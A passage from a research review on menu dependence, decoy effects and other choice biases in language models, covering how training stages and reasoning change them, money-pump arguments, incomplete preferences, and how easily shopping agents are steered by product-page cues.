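A model that ignores the brands and always chooses the last option scores −0.17, not zero, because adding a decoy cuts the target's share from a half to a third. DaVinci chose the last option almost every time, and its scores are close to what that habit would produce. If training had only taught it to read the options and apply fixed preferences, its scores would have risen to zero without any attraction effect, so the rise from −0.15 to −0.02 is not evidence that training created one. The rise from −0.17 to 0.08 does go past zero, but the effect was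 significant for only some of the products.

Flan-T5's score of −0.18 has another cause. Without a decoy, it chose the target, the more expensive brand, nearly 100% of the time, so the target's share had almost no room to rise. When an even more expensive decoy was added, some choices moved to the decoy, as if a high price counted in a product's favour.

The best evidence that tuning can produce a decoy effect comes from Flan-T5, where the score rose from −0.15 to 0.20 with cheaper targets, and Mistral-Instruct, where it rose from 0.03 to 0.24 with more expensive ones. Both increases were significant and followed instruction tuning alone. For preference training, there is only one before-and-after pair, DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003. The scores rose by 0.11 and 0.16, but the 0.11 rise only brought the score to about zero.

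GPT-4 had the largest decoy score in the study, 0.38 with more expensive targets. The prompt in this version of the test included one unrelated choice to show the format. DaVinci-003 scored 0.00 in the same version. GPT-4 also showed a clear attraction effect in the hiring experiment. But OpenAI never released GPT-4's pretrained version, so we can't tell from the score which stage of training caused the effect.

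The researchers scored the pretrained and tuned models differently. Pretrained models often answered a question with more questions, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers. For the tuned models, they read the generated text. The pretrained models' decoy scores stayed about as low when the prompt included example choices, so an unfamiliar format probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the pretrained and tuned models.

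The study's other tests give stronger evidence that tuning increases bias. One measured the certainty effect, a tendency to prefer a sure gain to a gamble with a higher average payoff. The score rose from 0.00 in DaVinci to 0.24 in DaVinci-002 and 0.67 in DaVinci-003, and it was also higher after tuning in the other two model families.

### Pretraining or fine-tuning

Three of the same researchers then asked whether such biases originate in fine-tuning or already exist in the pretrained model. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which set details such as the order of the training examples, and tested the resulting 12 models for 32 biases, not including the decoy effect.

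One test measured whether a model accepts a valid argument more readily when its conclusion is believable. OLMo averaged −0.20 after training on Tulu-2 and −0.23 after training on Flan, while T5 averaged 0.08 and 0.10 respectively. The sign of the score depended on the pretrained model, and the choice of dataset made little difference.

Across all 32 biases, the tuned models resembled others with the same pretraining more than others with the same instruction data. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group are more alike and more distinct from other groups. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretraining, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random. Even 0.104 is low, and the groups overlapped a good deal. Six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that others had tuned showed the same pattern.

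Three copies of OLMo trained on the same data with different random seeds scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. A study that trained only one copy could have reported a strong effect in either direction. The earlier decoy comparisons used one tuned copy of each model, so chance in training could account for some of the differences between the two versions.

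The two studies are compatible if pretraining largely determines which biases a model is prone to and tuning determines how strongly they appear. The pretrained-only model that relied on relative values in the slot-machine task also fits this account. But the second experiment covered only instruction tuning, so it can't show whether preference training or reward training would be equally limited in what it can change.

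### Reasoning and conversational models

The broadest comparison of fully trained models is *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, which sorted 20 models into reasoning and conversational groups by how they chose between gambles. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik built 324 questions from the three pairs of gambles in their regret analysis. They varied the order of the gambles, whether the amounts were gains or losses, whether the prompt stated the odds or listed past payoffs, and what explanation the model had to give. Each model answered each question ten times.

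The choices of three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with one another at above 0.8. They typically correlated with the choices of the leading conversational models at 0.6 or lower. This division remained when the researchers reworded the prompt.

Ge and colleagues measured sensitivity to order by swapping the two gambles and subtracting the average change in choice share from 1. If a model picks a gamble 90% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, it scores 0.4 on that question. The reasoning models scored close to 1, meaning order barely affected them, while it strongly affected the conversational models. The conversational models also reacted much more to the switch between gains and losses and to requests for an explanation. People were closer to the reasoning models on order and framing, so the conversational models' instability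 was not simply a learned human bias.

Every question had two gambles, so these results don't directly measure menu dependence. Low sensitivity to order should still make choices slightly more consistent when a menu grows, because an added option can change the positions of the others.

The researchers made closer comparisons using open models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like the conversational group, while the related model trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning group. The two versions of Qwen3-30B differed in the same way. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is the main difference. Their conclusion does not identify the stage of training, because developers can teach mathematical reasoning with worked examples, comparisons between answers, or rewards.

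### Olmo 3 after each stage

The Allen Institute for AI published a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each training stage of Olmo 3, its open model family, so the stages can be studied separately. The family includes two reasoning models, called Think, and one conversational model, called Instruct. All three went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training with DPO, then reward training.

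Ge and colleagues fitted their prospect theory equation to each checkpoint's choices. The table gives the correlation between the equation's predictions and the choices. A value near 1 means payoffs and probabilities predict the choices almost perfectly.

| Model | Gambles shown as | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | stated odds | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
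| 7B Instruct | past payoffs | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 7B Think | stated odds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7B Think | past payoffs | 0.61 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 32B Think | stated odds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 32B Think | past payoffs | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Ge and colleagues see no systematic effect of either preference training or reward training, and suggest that the two kinds of model diverge during supervised fine-tuning. With stated odds, the Think models already had a correlation of 1.00 after that stage. The other figures moved both up and down in the later stages. The Instruct model's training also supports the suggestion. Its developers started from the 7B Think checkpoint taken just after supervised fine-tuning, and a further round of supervised training was enough to lower the correlation from 1.00 to 0.80 with stated odds, and from 0.61 to 0.35 with past payoffs.

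The other reading starts from the 7B Think model's results with past payoffs, which rose from 0.61 to 0.96 after preference training and to 1.00 after reward training. This was the only case in which a reasoning model had much room to improve. The Think models' scores with stated odds were already as high as they could go, and the 32B model had little room with past payoffs. Noise in the sampled answers is an unlikely explanation for the 7B model's improvement, because the equation's estimate of how decisively the model chose between gains rose from 22 (95% interval roughly 17 to 31) to 1,000, the highest value the researchers allowed.

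Both readings seem right about different things. The 7B Think model changed during the two stages after supervised fine-tuning, but the same stages did little for the Instruct model, which had even more room to improve. So neither stage has a fixed effect across models. Each model also had only one training run, which matters because OLMo's biases varied so much between seeds.

Reward training made the 7B Think model's choices more predictable, but not clearly more profitable. An agent that always takes the higher average payoff has settings of 1 for both risk attitude and the weighting of probabilities. The model's settings were 0.98 and 0.86 after preference training, then 0.73 and 0.71 after reward training. The later settings are further from 1, though the margins of error overlap.

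The largest jump came with preference training. The second reading, if correct, doesn't support the simple claim that reward training makes choices orderly and preference training makes them erratic.

### Cues in the prompt

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports a larger comparison of the last two stages, in which reward training usually made a model's answers more susceptible to cues in the prompt. It covers two sizes of Tulu-3 and three of OLMo-2. Each comparison tested the checkpoint from after DPO and the final model trained from it on the same items. Susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of the increases were significant after a correction for the number of tests.

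The models' confidence on the questions without cues did not reliably fall, which suggests that they did not become easier to sway just because they were less sure of their answers. The 70B version of Tulu-3 was the exception and became neither easier nor harder to sway. Reward training had changed its weights 45 times less than the 8B version's, so the lack of an effect is not surprising.

This is consistent with the Olmo 3 results. A model can follow payoffs more closely when the prompt contains no cue, but also respond more strongly to a cue when there is one.

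Extended reasoning doesn't reliably stop cues from affecting a model's choices. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models a choice between a standard and a premium version of a product and changed only the description of the purchase. In one pair of descriptions, the buyer either had earned a small reward and wanted a treat or was making an ordinary purchase. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the cues suggested pleasure as when they suggested practicality.

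The Qwen 3 models can answer with or without extended reasoning, so the researchers could compare the two modes in the same trained model. Reasoning did not reduce the effect of the cues in any of the four sizes they tested, and it significantly increased the effect in the 8B and 14B models. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which both ran with reasoning on, were more sensitive to the cues on average than the largest Qwen model tested.

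The two products stayed the same throughout, so this is not menu dependence. It may not even be a mistake, since someone thinking about an upgrade probably does care more about quality than someone replacing a worn-out item, and a good shopping assistant should take that into account. An inferior third product usually gives no information about what the buyer wants, so a model could respond strongly to the cues and still ignore a decoy.

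The results in *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) are more favourable to reasoning. Models in several families satisfied the standard axioms of rational choice more often when they reasoned first. One of these, the independence axiom for gambles, is easily confused with IIA because of its name. Under this axiom, an agent who prefers A to B must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. The axiom doesn't cover adding options to a menu or removing them, so a model that satisfies it may still violate IIA.

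Tak and colleagues also found that reasoning made models more responsive to emotional prompts. When Qwen 3 (4B) reasoned without an emotional prompt, it gambled almost exactly when the gamble's average payoff was higher than the sure amount. When prompted to simulate fear, it almost never gambled at any payoff they tested.

Reasoning may make a model apply more thoroughly whatever the prompt presents as important, which would explain both this result and the shopping experiment. Such a model would look rational when the prompt contains only payoffs and probabilities, but suggestible when it also contains a mood or a reason for buying. A decoy is neither an instruction nor a statement about the buyer, so it is hard to say whether reasoning would strengthen or weaken its effect. None of these three experiments added an option to test this.

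### Training a model to have a chosen attitude to risk

Buchanan and Foster did retest IIA after training, in the work that also produced the copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) with different levels of decisiveness. They wanted to know whether someone who delegates investment choices to a model can first give it their own attitude to risk. They defined the value of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, as

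V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a higher β means a stronger dislike of risk. Consider a portfolio with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 40%, and another with a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15%. With β at 0.0001, which is almost neutral towards risk, their values are 11.8 and 8.0, so the model should take the first. With β at 0.0045, their values are 4.2 and 6.7, and it should take the second.

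For each training menu, the researchers calculated the log odds that these values implied and adjusted the model's weights until its log odds were close to them. The model learned the intended attitudes well. On menus it had not seen in training, its choices implied a β of 0.00009 for the first target and 0.0046 for the second.

The effect on IIA depended on the other training objectives. In an earlier version, the researchers trained the model essentially to match the target odds. In the final version, they added penalties for several kinds of instability, including any shift in the odds between two portfolios when a third, worse than both, was added to the options. The table also converts each index into a change in odds and, after adjusting for decisiveness (κ), into a change in value, using the same rough method as before.

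| Version of Llama 3.1 (8B) | IIA index | Change in odds | Decisiveness (κ) | Change in value (points of return) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.920 | 1.2-fold | 0.039 | 4.1 |
| Almost risk-neutral, earlier version | 0.355 | 4.6-fold | 0.733 | 2.1 |
| Risk-averse, earlier version | 0.587 | 2.4-fold | 0.660 | 1.3 |
| Almost risk-neutral, with the penalties | 0.948 | 1.1-fold | 1.001 | 0.1 |
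| Risk-averse, with the penalties | 0.800 | 1.5-fold | 0.719 | 0.6 |

Judging by the index alone, teaching the model a clear preference made it much more menu-dependent, and only the penalties brought it back to roughly where it began. But the earlier training also made the model 17 to 19 times more decisive. Judging by the last column, the underlying change in value probably shrank during that training, and the penalties then reduced it much further.

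This is good evidence that developers can reduce this kind of menu dependence by training against it. However, the penalties and the test used the same kind of added option, so the model might still respond to other kinds, such as a decoy aimed at one of the two portfolios. The added stability also came with slightly less consistent preferences in the risk-averse model, which formed a cycle in 5 of 120 test cases, compared with almost none in the earlier version. For the almost risk-neutral model, the researchers also enlarged the training data and trained for longer, so the penalties may not explain all of its improvement.

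The method also differs from ordinary preference training and reward training because the researchers supplied the exact odds they wanted. Developers can do that only when they can write the right preference as a formula.

### What these comparisons mix together

In Olmo 3 and the models in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, reward training came after preference training. Any change after the last stage is therefore the effect of reward training on a preference-trained model. The effect might be different in a model that went straight from supervised fine-tuning to reward training, or one that had reward training before preference training.

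Training data differ between stages and between developers. Meta's own instruction-trained model and the 8B version of Tulu-3 start from the same pretrained Llama 3.1. On matched items, *Many Biases, One Circuit* found susceptibility 0.15 to 0.16 lower in Meta's model than in Tulu-3 after reward training. That gap reflects all the differences between the two models' training, so it can't be attributed to any one method. The same applies to the difference between Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct, which showed decoy effects in opposite price directions and whose developers used different instruction data.

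When Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct choose differently, the cause could be the weights they got from training or the reasoning that Think does before it answers. Switching reasoning on and off in a single model, as with Qwen 3, isolates the effect of the reasoning. Comparing Think checkpoints with one another comes closer to isolating the effect of the weights, but training may also change how long or how carefully the model reasons.

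Decisiveness usually changes too, and the fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 show how much that can distort an index of menu dependence. Choice shares can also be misleading when a model always gives its most likely answer, because a small shift in value can move a share from 0% to 100% or not move it at all.

The largest gap is that the experiments that isolate reasoning or the later stages of training changed cues, order or presentation, but not the options themselves. *Instructed to Bias* did add decoys, but it has only one pair of models from before and after preference training and none for reward training. To compare the two kinds of training properly, researchers would have to start from one supervised checkpoint, give some copies preference training and others reward training on the same prompts, and use several seeds for each. They could then test every copy with and without a decoy,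 and with and without reasoning.

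## When menu dependence is a mistake, and what it costs

Buchanan and Foster showed that developers can train some menu dependence out of a model. Whether they should depends on whether menu dependence is a mistake. The standard argument that it is a mistake uses a money pump, a series of trades in which an agent keeps paying to swap what it has for something it prefers, but ends up with what it had at the start.

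### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose an agent prefers B to A when only those two are on offer, but prefers A to B when C is also on offer. The agent starts with A. A seller offers B in exchange for A and a penny, and the agent accepts. The seller then brings out C and offers to swap B for either A or C, again charging a penny. With C available, the agent prefers A, so it pays to get A back. The seller puts C away and repeats the two offers. After 100 rounds, the agent still owns A and has lost £2. The seller never has to part with C, because the agent never picks it.

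Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses pumps like this mainly against circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The central premise is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. Another premise is that an agent with a strict preference will give up at least a tiny amount to satisfy it, since otherwise the agent could avoid the pump by refusing every fee.

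The simple version of the pump works only on an agent that considers each offer in isolation. An agent with foresight would decline the first trade, because accepting it leads back to A with 2p less. An agent that remembers owning A could refuse to buy it back. The seller also has to control the menu, because the agent would make one trade at most if C were always or never available.

Foresight alone does not protect an agent if the seller asks for payment first. Gustafsson shows this for circular preferences, and the idea also applies to menu dependence. Suppose the seller gives the owner of A three options: pay a penny to keep A for good, swap A for C, or wait. If the agent waits, the seller will withdraw C and offer a free swap from A to B. The agent predicts that it would then take B. But while C is on offer, it prefers A to B even after paying a penny, so it pays. It could have kept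 A for nothing by waiting and then turning down B. Memory would still help if the agent used it to stick to the preference it had when C was available.

The most a seller can charge for a full round is the amount by which C changes the value of A relative to B. If B is worth 3p more than A without C, and A is worth 4p more than B with C, the limit is 7p. For the twelve models that chose between portfolios, rough estimates of this change ranged from 0.4 to 6.6 percentage points of return. They would limit the loss only for pairs where the model's preference reversed, and reversals were probably uncommon.

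Randomness makes the money pump less reliable. If the shares from the oven experiment were one buyer's probabilities, and there were no fees, a buyer who owned the mid-sized Panasonic would swap it for the Emerson 57% of the time. Once the larger Panasonic appeared, the buyer would swap back 60% of the time, so both swaps would happen in 34% of attempts. But a buyer who chose the Emerson 57% of the time and the mid-sized Panasonic 43% of the time, with or without the third oven, would still make both swaps in 25% of attempts. More than two thirds of the loss would therefore come from randomness rather than from the third oven.

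### Menus that carry information

*Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) argues that nobody can judge whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses two of Sen's examples.

A dinner guest politely declines the last apple in the basket. If the basket holds two apples, the same guest takes one. Adding an apple reverses the guest's choice between an apple and nothing, but the guest has done nothing odd. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, because it leaves none for anyone else.

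In the other example, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and the person accepts. If the acquaintance offers tea or cocaine, the person stays at home, because the offer is evidence about the host. Suppose tea in a drug-free house is worth 10 to the guest, staying at home 6, and tea in a house where people take cocaine 2. A guest who thinks the house is 90% likely to be drug-free values the invitation at 9.2 and goes. Once the host offers cocaine, the guest knows the house isn't drug-free, so tea is worth only 2 and the guest stays at home. The guest still values each outcome the same. Agents trained on reward can likewise learn from an added option when they are unsure what the others are worth.

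A simple money pump would not work on the tea guest. Withdrawing the offer of cocaine doesn't restore the guest's good opinion of the host, so the original preference for tea doesn't come back. Researchers could run a similar test on an AI agent by asking it to choose between A and B, adding C, then removing C and asking again, all in one conversation. If the agent learned something from C, the effect should last. If the agent returns to its first choice, it is less likely that C affected the choice by giving the agent information. The hiring and portfolio experiments put each menu in a separate prompt, so they can't distinguish these explanations.

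Bossert and Suzumura show how to fit norms like the guest's into the standard theory of choice. They list the options that a norm forbids on each menu, and require the agent to choose the best of what remains. For the apples, the list has one entry, the apple when it is the only one. A guest who prefers an apple to nothing but leaves the last one meets this requirement on both menus.

Their approach places almost no limits on what the norms can be, so someone who invented a norm after seeing each choice could make any behaviour fit the theory. The theory can be used to test behaviour only if the researcher states the norm before seeing the choices.

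### When redescription excuses everything

Besides appealing to norms, someone could excuse a reversal by redescribing the options. They could defend the shopping agent by saying that a Panasonic with a larger model beside it is a different option from a Panasonic without one. Gustafsson objects that if people could describe outcomes as finely as they liked, every apparent violation of rationality would disappear.

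Gustafsson responds by treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. For example, someone might prefer staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to going mountaineering. But when home and mountaineering are the only options, they choose mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly.

Gustafsson argues that the person may reasonably care about being a coward, but not about which alternative happened to be available. The outcome to compare is therefore "staying at home without being a coward", whatever the menu was. If the person also prefers mountaineering to that outcome, their preferences form a circle that a seller could exploit. Otherwise, their preferences don't form a circle.

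It is harder to say whether regret is a mistake. A regret-sensitive agent thinks it worse to win £6 after turning down £18 than to win £6 after turning down nothing. Gustafsson holds that it is irrational to care whether you could have kept something better, so this kind of regret seems to be a mistake in itself. People who count disappointment as a real harm will disagree. A money pump can't resolve the dispute, because the two sides also disagree about whether the agent has returned to its starting position.

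The proposal also requires a judgement about which differences matter, and that judgement can't come from the agent's choices. To that extent, Gustafsson's answer to redescription supports Sen's point. When an AI agent acts for someone else, that person's interests are the outside standard for deciding which differences matter. A user may well care about taking the last apple, but gets the same microwave oven whatever else was in the shop. If the agent learns nothing about the other ovens from an extra one, it is a mistake by that standard to let the extra one change the purchase.

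### Rules about options already turned down

Some researchers have proposed that agents with incomplete preferences should let the options they pass up affect their choices, because this can protect them from losses. An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of someone who may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar comes with the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. If the person were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg.

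Such a gap can lead to a loss. Suppose an agent has the egg and the dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but the agent ends up a dollar poorer. This differs from the earlier pumps because the agent's preferences allow each trade but don't require it.

Thornley's solution is that an agent should never choose something it likes strictly less than an option it has already turned down. The agent has turned down the egg with the dollar, so it can't accept the egg alone and keeps the album. An agent that had never been offered the dollar could choose either. The two agents have the same preferences and face the same menu, but one of them can't choose the egg because of an option it passed up earlier.

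Thornley also argues that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, assuming that its strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose the agent turns down A and then has to choose between B and C, and it prefers B to C. The rule could force it to choose C only by ruling out B for being worse than A. But then C would also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw both outcomes would never have turned down A.

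This argument doesn't extend to an agent whose strict preferences change with the menu. In the first money pump, the rule would stop the agent from buying back A, because having A and 2p less is worse than having the A it gave up. The agent would be left with B and a loss of 1p. But it prefers A to B when C is on offer, so the rule limits the loss by overriding a preference, and the conflict that caused the loss remains.

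Gustafsson rejects rules of this kind. He holds that only the options an agent can still reach should affect what it is rational to choose, and that an option it turned down earlier is a sunk cost. Thornley instead asks whether money pumps give us reason to expect advanced AI agents to have complete preferences. Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, an agent could follow the rule and avoid the losses. But it would need a record of what it had turned down, and a language model that starts each session afresh doesn't have one unless someone puts it in the prompt.

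A reply in the forum discussion *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* raises a related doubt. Money pumps assume that an agent cares only about the state it ends up in, but it might care about the whole course of events. Such an agent could object to the round trip itself. This objection has the same difficulty as redescription, because almost any series of choices makes sense for an agent that wants that series.

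Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops a more formal version of the rule, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent considers the plans its preferences allow and picks any that was not strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. The rule only breaks ties, so it never requires the agent to choose against its preferences. Petersen proves that an agent can use it to avoid both accepting sure losses and passing up sure gains, even when outcomes are uncertain. The result matters to AI safety because Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to design agents willing to be shut down.

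One worry is that the rule gradually fills the gaps in the agent's preferences, so that after enough choices the agent behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen and Eric Chen answer with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but either choice was open at the start. Petersen proves that, for agents that don't know what choices lie ahead, the rule fills no gaps if no new options appear, and only a limited number if they do. A reader objected in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that this just moves the problem to the beginning, when the agent fills all its gaps at once by choosing a plan.

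### An agent made of bargaining parts

Another defence of menu dependence treats the agent as several parts that have to agree. *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?*, a short forum post, gives the example of a person with an introverted part and an extroverted part. The extrovert likes a dinner party best, then a walk with a friend, then staying at home alone. The introvert has the opposite ranking. If the only options are the party and the walk, and the extrovert has a little more influence, the person goes to the party. If staying at home is also an option, the walk becomes a fair compromise.

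*Reason-based choice* (De Clippel and Eliaz, 2012) gives a precise version with two parts that rank the options by different criteria. Each part gives an option one point for every option on the menu ranked below it. The agent then takes the lower of each option's two scores and chooses the option for which it is highest. The table applies this to the two wines from earlier, A (rated 4.2, £12) and B (rated 3.7, £7), with one part ranking only by rating and the other only by price.

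| Added wine | A's scores (rating, price) | B's scores | Added wine's scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | – | tie |
| Rated 4.0, £14 (decoy) | 2, 1 | 0, 2 | 1, 0 | A |
| Rated 4.6, £20 (extreme) | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | A |
| Rated 4.1, £11 (close substitute) | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | the added wine |

The decoy breaks the tie because it leaves A as the only wine that doesn't come last on either criterion. The same rule produces the compromise effect. In this example, the rule doesn't produce the similarity effect, because it always picks the substitute over both original wines.

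Each part keeps a fixed ranking, so an agent like this can violate IIA without any part being confused. The account might suit an AI agent that has to balance several aims, such as the one that voted between two moral theories. But it doesn't justify paying 2p to get back to A, which leaves both parts worse off. They would reject the round trip if they bargained over the whole series of trades instead of one trade at a time. Bargaining is also only one of several mechanisms that could produce the decoy results from language models.

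### How easily shopping agents are steered

Few real sellers can trade back and forth with the same agent. The more likely harm is that a seller influences a single purchase, and the best evidence on this comes from experiments that changed the products' details rather than which products were offered.

For *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep and colleagues ran more than 80,000 shopping trials with 17 models, most of them from 2025. In the main experiments, an agent had two product pages open in a simulated shop and had to add the better product to its cart. The researchers used 50 pairs of similar products and altered the pages, for example by adding that a product was a best seller. Thirty people made 50 choices each from the same set of trials.

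The table shows how much each feature changed a product's chance of being chosen, in percentage points. For the last column, the researchers gave both products the same rating and price.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Seen first | Added message | Added message, products matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 4.0 | 9.9 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 16.7 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
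| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 13.4 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | −9.2 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | −2.0 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 88.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that the models were more easily influenced than people on every dimension they measured. The evidence is clearest for ratings. The added messages had a larger effect than the human estimate in eight of the 17 models and a smaller effect in the other nine. The much larger effects in the last column have no human comparison. The human figures are also imprecise because they come from only 30 people, and among the human effects, only that of the messages was statistically significant.

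A large effect isn't always a mistake either. A higher rating and a lower price are good reasons to choose a product, and the most effective message, that the review site Wirecutter had made a product its top pick, would be useful if true. GPT-4.1 Nano's habit of choosing whichever product it saw first is harder to defend.

The models often seemed to follow a simple order of priorities, with ratings ahead of price. When the ratings were equal, the effect of a lower price rose from 30 to 93 points in Llama 4 Maverick and from 25 to 76 in GPT-5. The size of the price difference mattered much less than which product was cheaper. An agent that chooses this way may pay far too much for a product with a slightly better rating.

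But it need not be menu-dependent. An agent that always buys the highest-rated product, and the cheapest if there is a tie, has one fixed ranking of all products. Adding a decoy would never change its choice between two other products, although a seller could easily steer it with fake reviews. So these experiments show that sellers can influence AI agents, but they don't test IIA. A smaller experiment with three products doesn't test it either, because it never offered the same two products with and without the third. Opening a third tab beside each of the original 50 pairs would test IIA.

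What users tell an agent can greatly affect its choice. The added messages had almost no effect when Cherep and colleagues told six models that the user didn't trust expert recommendations. When told that the user valued such recommendations highly, the models followed the messages almost every time and mostly ignored price and ratings. An instruction can therefore protect a user from one kind of influence, but a model may apply it more rigidly than the user intended.

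*AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence about losses, because it used a task with measurable payoffs. The researchers adapted the task from research on people and tried four ways of influencing the choice: setting a default, making a suggestion, highlighting information, and using nudges that a model of human decision-making had identified as the most helpful. The language models responded far more than people did, including to weak cues that changed people's choices only slightly. As a result, the models sometimes earned more and sometimes less.

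The models also sometimes paid too much for information or ignored information they already had. Asking them to reason step by step, or showing them examples of human choices, did not reliably help. Some recent reasoning models came close to human levels of sensitivity, but only in some configurations and with much more computation.
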